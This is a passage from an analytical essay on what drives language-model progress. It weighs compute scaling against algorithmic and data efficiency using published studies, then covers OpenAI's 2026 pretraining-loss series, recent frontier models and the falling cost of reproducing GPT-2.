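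Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one particular model to another. They used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. More parameters and more data accounted for 95% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2, and 81% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3.

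The 95% supports Howard less strongly than it seems to, because the formula bases every model's algorithmic quality on its publication date, whatever its developers did. Only about a year separates the 2018 transformer from GPT-2, so the formula could hardly have attributed much of the progress to algorithms.

The 22,000 figure has problems too. Ho and colleagues didn't observe a gain of even 10,000 anywhere in their data. They also couldn't tell how much of the gain came from better text and how much from better use of the same text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho discusses Parker Whitfill's objection that some laboratories have better algorithms than others at any given time. Ignoring this could make the estimated yearly rate as much as nine times too high.

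### Looking for the gains one at a time

If training really became thousands of times more efficient, it should be possible to identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They date the 22,000-fold gain to 2012–2023 and compare it with seven orders of magnitude of growth in compute.

The team began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model at a time. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

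| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalisation before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

Even multiplied together, these gains come to less than 10, and multiplying them overstates their combined effect. The team built a "retro" transformer with four components changed back to older versions. The separate gains multiplied to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. For the modern transformer compared with an LSTM, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

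Gundlach and colleagues suspect that a language model's components work best with the others they were designed for, so replacing one with an older version could exaggerate how much of the progress came from that component. Similarly, a modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much of the car's progress came from engines.

The team used published estimates for improvements that were too hard to test at this size. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, might give a factor of 2, better data up to 3 and better tokenisers about 1.6. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a total of about 76. Reaching 22,000 would require another factor of about 290.

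### A gain that grows with compute

The team's explanation is that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM isn't a fixed number. They trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and fitted the best loss each could reach with training compute C:

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the text's unpredictability. The difference between the exponents matters because it means the transformer's loss falls faster. As noted above, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at a loss of 5.3. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much.

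When the two formulas are set equal, the compute an LSTM needs to match the transformer grows as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4. But the modern and retro transformers had nearly the same exponent as each other, so the gains from the newer components should stay small at any size.

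Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, and reconstructed a total gain of 3,360 times. The total is the product of the gains from each part, so each part's share has to be calculated from logarithms, which add.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
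| Better split between parameters and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two gains depend on scale. Together they make a factor of 1,309, which is 88% of the reconstructed progress on a log scale (log 1,309 / log 3,360 = 0.88). The reconstructed total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The team suggests that better data, tokenisers, small innovations they didn't test or errors in the exponents could explain the gap.

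These numbers rest on very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, a quarter of the size of the first GPT, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute, so small errors in the exponents change the result greatly. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. With a looser way of varying the curve, it ranged from 17 to more than 2 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is more reliable than the estimated total of 3,360.

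The LSTM comparison is the other weak point. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and the team acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap. But the short training passages may have helped the LSTM. They were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues cite similar evidence from earlier work on speech modelling, in which Droppo and Elibol found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. But I would want to see the experiment repeated with models a hundred times larger before relying on any particular multiplier.

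### Whether a better split is a new algorithm

The factor of 3.7 in the table comes from the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues made to Kaplan and colleagues' advice. For 10^22 FLOP of training compute, the older rule gives about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, roughly one token per parameter. The later rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens. Both models take the same amount of compute to train, but the smaller one should reach a lower loss.

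Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which they assumed to be right, to calculate how much compute developers would save by switching from Kaplan and colleagues' recommendations to the newer ones. The saving is a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7 at 10^23. The older recommendations therefore wasted little compute near the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and wasted a lot only when developers built much larger models. These figures assume that developers followed each set of recommendations exactly, and it is unclear how many did.

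It is debatable whether to call this correction an algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues do, because it lets a developer reach the same loss with less compute. It also took research to find, and a laboratory could have kept it secret. But it didn't require a new way for a model to process text or learn from it, and a developer who already had the code for GPT-3 could have applied it by changing two numbers.

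The correction counts as algorithmic progress for someone budgeting compute. It fits better under scaling if the question is whether enlarging a model requires new inventions, since it concerns how much of each ingredient to add. Classifying it either way doesn't change the overall picture, because the transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain in both cases.

### Old ideas and new compute

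The transformer was introduced in 2017, before any of the GPT models. As Howard said, OpenAI could enlarge GPT into GPT-2 without another idea like the transformer. But the enlargement improved the model as much as it did because of the architecture. On the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by 19% for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM. An LSTM would need about a 24-fold increase to get the same 19% cut.

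When an algorithm saves more compute at larger scales, the credit for progress can't be divided cleanly between algorithms and compute. Suppose the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 8 at a small budget and 350 at a large one. The additional factor of about 44 requires both the transformer and the larger budget, so the arithmetic is consistent with crediting it to either.

Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can change the measured efficiency gain. They consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, with no new algorithms invented along the way. The efficiency gain from these models grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when they are compared with ordinary transformers.

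The factor of 2 may be too low at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts also grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20. The estimated rates differ, but both studies suggest that the transformer isn't the only idea whose value rises with scale. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering the training text helps at small compute budgets but hurts at large ones.

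If the value of an idea depends on scale, small experiments can miss it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, which found that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. More compute can therefore lead to better algorithms as well as larger models, because it lets researchers see which ideas are worth keeping.

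### The contribution of better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments can't show what better text contributes. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to calling all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress", because much of it comes from data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly by training models with different combinations of published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo 2's. The text ranged from a public imitation of GPT-2's web pages to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to choose useful pages from a much larger crawl. Since losses on different texts aren't comparable, Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy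 benchmarks.

Better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 times, and better model recipes gave 3.7 times. Changing both at once gave 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. This is much less than the 44 times you would get by multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar shortfall in their ablations.

Patel and Han doubt that these proportions hold for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so its training data matters more. Many improvements to model design save no compute in a small run, but make larger models possible by keeping very large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. The results also depend on the benchmarks. The Pile, which includes scientific papers and program code, produced worse results than the older web text on these multiple-choice questions, but might have produced better results on a programming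 test.

The result still complicates the view that progress comes simply from scale. A developer who replaces crude web text with carefully chosen pages has changed how the model is trained, even if the training code stays the same.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

Several researchers have tried to put the gain from all such improvements into one yearly figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability and assumes that

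capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The study estimates k from families of Llama models, which Meta trained at several sizes, and then calculates b for other models. In the central estimate, k is 0.168 and b rises by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Other Llama families give other values of k, and the answer then ranges from 1 to 50.

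The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with risks from AI, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher set a series of thresholds on a benchmark index and, for each one, identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell each year by a median of 16-fold across thresholds and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold per year.

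| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, 2019–2025, small models | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1 | Not stated |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | All training, author's best guess | 10 | 2–50 |
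| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 20 | 2–200 |

The range for Ho and colleagues comes from a later recalculation with updated data and is much wider than the one they first published. The narrow range for Patel and Han covers only the noise in their small experiment.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher asks how quickly a developer can match a capability that already exists. That developer can train on the earlier model's output and already knows the goal is achievable. Ho and colleagues measured progress in pretraining loss, which excludes gains from post-training and from the longer reasoning of recent models. Scher's figure of 20 and Ho and colleagues' figure of 3 could therefore both be right.

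Noise accounts for much of the rest. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that a trend line through those two models implies a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times. Scher left Grok 4 out of the main analysis because its compute was too uncertain, but the yearly gains at individual thresholds still ranged from 2 to 30,000 times.

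Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. He first blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the average fell only from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew that criticism but still argued that newer models may have been trained more directly for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. He agreed, though, that 3 was too low a figure for catching up. Their forecasts for the following year were closer than this dispute might suggest. Scher expected the necessary compute to fall 20-fold, and Shah expected it to fall about 13-fold.

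Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that all give a halving time of six to eight months, and argues that they measure different things. One measures the price of using a model, which can fall without any change in the cost of training a new one.

The yearly gain if compute stopped growing is also hard to estimate. Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which put the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the same analysis gives a 155-fold gain. Efficiency's doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to 13, and nearly all of the remaining gain still comes from the switch to the transformer.

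## Frontier models from 2023 to 2026

Researchers can examine the small models used in efficiency experiments in detail, but the companies that build the most capable models rarely disclose parameter counts, training text or compute, and they change several things from one model to the next. Abilities clearly kept growing after GPT-4, but the evidence for why is indirect. The most useful evidence is a series of pretraining losses that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026.

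### OpenAI's loss series

In that post for OpenAI, Pachocki plotted the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and linked several values to abilities.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the true token | Model | Ability Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
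| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Recent models | "Transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model he doesn't name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50–51% | Future models | Unknown |

The losses are official, and the probabilities are converted from them assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention for a loss. A loss of 0.99 becomes e^−0.99, or 37%, and 0.76 becomes 47%. With base-2 logarithms, the probabilities would be 50% and 59%. Either way, these are geometric means, and single tokens vary widely around them, from a closing bracket, which is nearly certain, to the name of a new variable, which may be very hard to predict.

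An improvement from 37% to 47% per token compounds over a long text. Over 100 tokens of typical code, lowering the loss by 0.23 per token makes the true text about ten billion (e^23) times more probable. The same compounding made exact-match scores jump in the calculations of Schaeffer and colleagues. Compounding explains why a modest change in loss could matter a great deal for long tasks, but not why any particular ability should appear at a loss of 0.76 rather than 0.85.

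Pachocki made these links after seeing what each model could do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted where each capability would fall on the chart.

The mathematics case is the most detailed. OpenAI's staff had been giving their models open problems for more than a year, and after they switched to the model at 0.76, solutions began arriving one after another in a single chat thread. This is better evidence than a list of milestones because it compares results on the same kind of problem before and after the switch. But the switch replaced the whole model, so its post-training may have changed along with its loss. Mowshowitz also points out that everything about these models tends to improve over time, so lower loss and better mathematics would go together even if one hadn't caused the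 other.

### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI measured all these losses on its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of training. Using a fixed text makes the models easier to compare, but a model trained on a larger share of code would look better on this chart without improving as much at other tasks. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

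Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this concern, doubts that it is right but accepts that it could be, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because every model is tested on the same code and an unusually hard passage would raise all their losses together.

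The possible change of tokeniser is a more serious problem. OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens in GPT-4 to about 200,000 in GPT-4o, and a larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer pieces. Suppose it produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code. A model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.91/0.95, or 0.96 per token, and would appear worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, a flat stretch after GPT-4 could hide real progress. This couldn't explain a fall in loss among later models that share the newer tokeniser.

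Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring bits per byte to compare developers that use different tokenisers. This divides the total loss over a text by its length in bytes, which doesn't depend on how a program splits it:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2).

Microsoft didn't need the conversion because, with OpenAI's permission, it tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code with the same tokeniser. It got 0.819, which Suleyman said was in the same range as the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026. If Pachocki is right that pretraining loss largely determines ability, MAI-2 should perform about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol after equally good post-training.

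Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of the measure. Developers use different test sets and training mixtures, perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, it misses gains made outside pretraining, and nobody knows the floor, which is the loss that would remain even with perfect prediction. The size of the recent gains depends on that floor. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove a quarter of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.3, but almost half if it were 0.6. The curve will flatten near the floor, where he expects smaller drops in loss to bring larger leaps in ability.

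A model can also have a low loss and still be wrong. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind have made this point. A model that has learned a common mistake will predict text containing that mistake very well. These weaknesses matter more because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity.

### Nearly three years with little change in loss

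Even taken at face value, the series doesn't show that ability simply follows pretraining loss. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly with reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. The training rewards chains of thought that end in a correct answer. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent example. Reasoning models use more computation per answer, and developers can increase that amount without changing the model's parameters. According to OpenAI's results, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored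 88.8% on a test of programming tasks, and 91.9% in a mode that divides the work among several copies of the model.

Scores from many developers show the same shift. According to Epoch AI, models without this training gained about 6 points a year on its capability index. These reasoning models set the records between September 2024 and October 2025:

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
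| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 |

From o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro, the record rose by about 13 points a year. Measured from o1, it rose by 9 to 10 points a year, because almost half of the total rise came in the first three months. Reasoning models improved faster than the others from either starting point. The index's points come from a statistical model of benchmark scores, so a point near the top may not represent the same improvement as a point near the bottom.

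GPT-4.5, which OpenAI developed under the name Orion, came closest to a pure scale-up in these years. In late 2024, The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* relayed press reports that employees saw less improvement in Orion than in the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It also cited Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, as telling Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

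OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In the company's convention, a whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase, so half a number would be about tenfold, though OpenAI has not published a parameter count. *OpenAI just released GPT-5* (Lee, 2025) treated the model as the GPT-5 that people had been expecting and as a demonstration of the "power and limits" of pretrained models.

The index supports the word "limits". Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led for about a year and o1 for a little over three months, the two longest leads so far. Since o1's lead began on 17 December 2024, it must have lasted until Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared at the end of March. GPT-4.5 came out in between and did not overtake o1, although it was much larger and o1 was a reasoning model two months older.

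The scale-up seems to have lowered the loss. On Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-4.5 scores better than the models on the flat stretch and about the same as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. GPT-5 came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If it also sits between them on the chart, its pretraining loss was worse than GPT-4.5's, but post-training more than made up for this and GPT-5 reached 150 on Epoch's index.

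The sources for the essay on Orion were right that enlarging the pretrained model was bringing smaller returns at the time. But the essay wrongly drew the broader conclusion that AI was approaching saturation below the level of a human expert, because it underestimated how much developers could get from a base model they already had.

A supporter of scaling can reply that reinforcement learning needs a strong base model. As Dwarkesh explains in *The sample efficiency black hole*, the training has a model attempt a task many times and makes the successful attempts more likely. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. Pretraining therefore limits which abilities reinforcement learning can strengthen, much as Pachocki maintains.

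Dwarkesh, who hosts an AI podcast, thinks more and better data has driven most of the progress. He sees reinforcement learning as a way of turning compute into training data. Developers also use demonstrations and grading rubrics from hundreds of human experts for each skill, even one as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, so a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have processed 100,000 times as many.

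Part of his evidence is job advertisements from companies that recruit these experts, which show what developers pay for but not how much it improves their models. If he is right, though, recent models differ from GPT-2, which could translate a little although nobody had trained it to. A newer model that edits spreadsheets well may have been trained on thousands of spreadsheet-editing tasks, so its success wouldn't be an unexpected result of scale.

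### The steep fall in 2026

OpenAI's loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz calls the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap, and the chart includes an unreleased model with an even lower loss.

OpenAI attributes most of this acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. Pachocki adds that AI itself contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He doesn't divide the credit between research and compute, so his account doesn't show whether scaling a fixed recipe is enough. The loss figures don't separate the two either. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a 16% cut in loss, like the step from 0.91 to 0.76, takes about ten times as many parameters. But they fitted the formula to web text, so the comparison is rough, and a better recipe could have produced the same cut with no extra parameters.

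OpenAI's public statements emphasize research. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, Greg Brockman, the company's president, describes GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research. At the same release, Pachocki, the chief scientist, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". The chart supports his prediction so far, although he had probably already seen results from models that weren't public.

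Although he is the main advocate of the loss curve, he doesn't expect larger computers alone to keep pushing it down. His expectations for 2027 also depend on algorithms. He thinks AI could bring a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining, as it recently did in mathematics, because deep learning researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

It is less clear how much everyday usefulness improved as the loss fell. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines OpenAI's data on real tasks inside the company, measured by how long they would take a person. The length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks a program can mark, while real work is messier. Progress could still have been rapid, because the forecasts were very steep,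 and four months is a short period. Still, OpenAI's loss had begun to drop quickly before those months, and performance on its own research tasks showed no comparable surge.

Some of the year's gains apparently needed no larger model. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, after seven days. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), the newer version scored 4 points higher than its predecessor on the firm's combined index and 1 point below Astra. It cost $0.72 per task, against $3.26 for Astra. Apart from a larger discount on reused input, its price per token matched GPT-6 Sol's, which suggests that the two models are similar in size but doesn't prove it. It also wrote 10 to 30% more tokens, so longer reasoning may account for some of the improvement. OpenAI could hardly have pretrained a frontier model from scratch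 in a week, so the most likely explanation, though still a guess, is further post-training.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Of the frontier models in this period, its case most resembles GPT-2's, because a dangerous ability improved suddenly and Anthropic said it hadn't aimed for that improvement.

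Anthropic keeps its own capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On that index, the rise to Mythos was between 1.86 and 4.28 times as steep as the earlier trend. The whole range indicates acceleration, but it is too wide to show whether the speed of progress less than doubled or more than quadrupled. A single strong model at the end of a short series can also steepen any line fitted through the last few points.

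Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model for its cyber skills and attributed them to general progress in programming and reasoning. That statement concerns Anthropic's intentions, and the training could still have included much that was relevant. A model that has practised finding and repairing errors in programs has learned much of what it needs to find exploitable ones. An attack also requires many correct steps in a row, so small gains in reliability at each step could make rare successes frequent. The skill could therefore have surprised Anthropic without any sudden change inside the model.

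Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to Claude speeding up its own development. It didn't say whether the researchers had found a better training recipe, better data or a way to train a larger model. OpenAI's explanation of its falling loss omits the same detail.

Unconfirmed reports describe Mythos as larger than Anthropic's previous models. If they are right, size probably contributed to its skills, and the jump would be more like the one from GPT to GPT-2. OpenAI's published results allow GPT-3 to be compared with smaller models trained on the same text in the same way, but nobody outside Anthropic can make that comparison for Mythos. The reports therefore can't show that size was the main cause, or even that a smaller model with the same post-training would have lacked the skills.

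Loss figures for successive Claude models on the same text would help show where the jump began. If Mythos had a much lower loss than earlier models, the jump would have begun in pretraining; otherwise, post-training would be the better explanation. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic to publish these figures, but he suspects that American securities law makes this difficult for now. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and the restrictions on what it could say were due to last until 14 December 2026.

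### GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reported scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 42.4% on a second test, ExploitGym. The Decoder reports that Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, scored about 80% on ExploitBench, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had matched Mythos Preview on that test. Astra's score of 100% means only that ExploitBench is now too easy to measure further progress.

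These scores don't quite fit a threshold at a loss of 0.8. By Microsoft's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol's base model has a loss of roughly 0.82, still above that threshold, yet the finished model succeeded on more than three quarters of ExploitBench. Pachocki's figures are approximate, though, and he may have had more demanding abilities in mind.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Reports about its design are more specific and describe an architecture with "recurrent depth". An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once, while a model with recurrent depth passes it through some layers several times, so it does more calculation with the same parameters.

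If GPT-3 ran the middle 48 of its 96 layers three times and the rest once, each token would go through 192 layer passes instead of 96. Computation per token would roughly double, and training on D tokens would take about 12 × N × D FLOP instead of 6 × N × D, where N is the parameter count. N wouldn't change, so the increase would appear in a comparison by training compute but not in one by parameters.

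Repeated layers also differ from chain-of-thought reasoning, which leaves the pretraining loss unchanged. They can lower that loss directly, because a model with recurrent depth does its extra calculation on every token it predicts, including during pretraining. Some of the 2026 fall in loss on OpenAI's chart could have come from such a change, although nothing OpenAI has published establishes that it did.

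If the reports are correct, OpenAI changed the model's design for Astra, so Astra can't support the claim that scaling an existing design is enough, however much compute OpenAI also added. A defender of that claim could answer that the new design uses an old idea, since researchers published a transformer with repeated layers in 2018, and that OpenAI needed today's computers to make it useful. Gundlach and colleagues made a similar argument about the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grew with compute.

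The software around a model can also change its results. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured that score using software with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. With the foundation's standard software, the same model scored 62.7%. That 37-point gap is larger than many of the differences between successive models that people have attributed to scale.

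## How quickly and cheaply others reproduce a larger model

Withholding a model protects people from it only until someone else builds one as good. Attempts to reproduce GPT-2 and GPT-3 show how long copying them took and what made it difficult.

Howard made a forecast the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2. GPT had taken eight graphics processors (GPUs) a month to train, so he assumed that a model with ten times the parameters would need 80 of them for the same month. Amazon rented out servers with eight GPUs for $7.34 an hour:

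10 servers × 720 hours × $7.34 ≈ $53,000.

He doubled this to allow for trial and error, giving his figure of about $100,000. Someone willing to wait could instead buy eight GPUs and run them for ten months, for around $20,000 plus the cost of data and mistakes. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

His price estimate for a single run was close. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy later calculated that OpenAI had used 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000 in total, according to the figures that Willison (2026) quotes.

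Howard worried that this barrier would keep out many of the small groups that might build defences, but not a foreign government that wanted to influence an election.

### Two student copies of GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model by June 2019, about four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. He had never worked with a transformer before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimates that he spent 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project. The small bill is misleading because Google lent him a cluster of processors for about a week. He believed the cluster was more powerful than OpenAI's. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

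His copy turned out to be much worse than the original. With OpenAI's help, he compared their perplexities on three standard texts:

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

In an *Addendum*, Leahy judged that his model was probably less dangerous as a text generator than the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published. He had used the right number of parameters and at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so he blamed the model's weaker performance on differences in the training setup. Without OpenAI's training code, he had to guess at details such as the learning-rate schedule. He thought the faults would be easy to fix but decided not to release the model.

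Two master's students at Brown University, also new to language modelling, succeeded in reproducing GPT-2 in August 2019. Google again provided the cloud computing, which cost about $50,000 according to *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues). The students adapted the published code of Grover, a similar language model, and kept most of its settings. They had to collect their own version of GPT-2's training text without knowing exactly how OpenAI had filtered the pages. Their model reached perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, and they published its parameters.

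Grover is probably much of the reason the Brown students did better than Leahy, because it gave them settings that already worked for a model of this kind. Leahy's failure shows that a developer can match another model's size and compute and still get a much weaker model.

Withholding GPT-2 delayed a good public copy by about six months. By the time OpenAI published the full model in November, others had released larger ones. Training had not become noticeably cheaper in the meantime. The students who reproduced GPT-2 needed donated computers and working training settings, and both were available within months.

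### The falling price of a GPT-2-class model

The price has fallen a lot since then. Karpathy's *nanochat*, a small open program for training language models, tracks the shortest time needed to beat GPT-2 on CORE, an average of 22 tests. Each recent run in the table used one server with eight H100 GPUs, which rents for about $24 an hour. The October 2025 figure comes from Willison, who reported that a 12-hour run slightly outperformed GPT-2.

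| Date | Training time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (the original GPT-2) | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| October 2025 | 12 hours | $290 |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 |

Someone using spare capacity that the provider can reclaim at any time might pay only $15. RepoPilot's automated summary of the project mentions a later record of 1.65 hours on 14 March, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly price.

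A lower figure from 2024 is for the smallest version of GPT-2. Willison (2024) reported that in May of that year, Karpathy's earlier program, llm.c, trained this version in 90 minutes for $20. A few days later, Willison gave about $20 as the price of a "GPT-2 class" model, but the full GPT-2 has about 12 times as many parameters as the one llm.c trained.

The cost of training a model to match GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, from $43,000 to $73, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data. The project's records show the effect of data. Between February and March 2026, contributors replaced the training text with a collection from Nvidia, and training time dropped from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

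These prices cover one run of a recipe someone else has already worked out. The comparison also depends on CORE, and a model that beats GPT-2 on those tests may not write as well. Still, withholding GPT-2 would no longer keep a hobbyist from getting a model of its class.

### The slower reproduction of GPT-3

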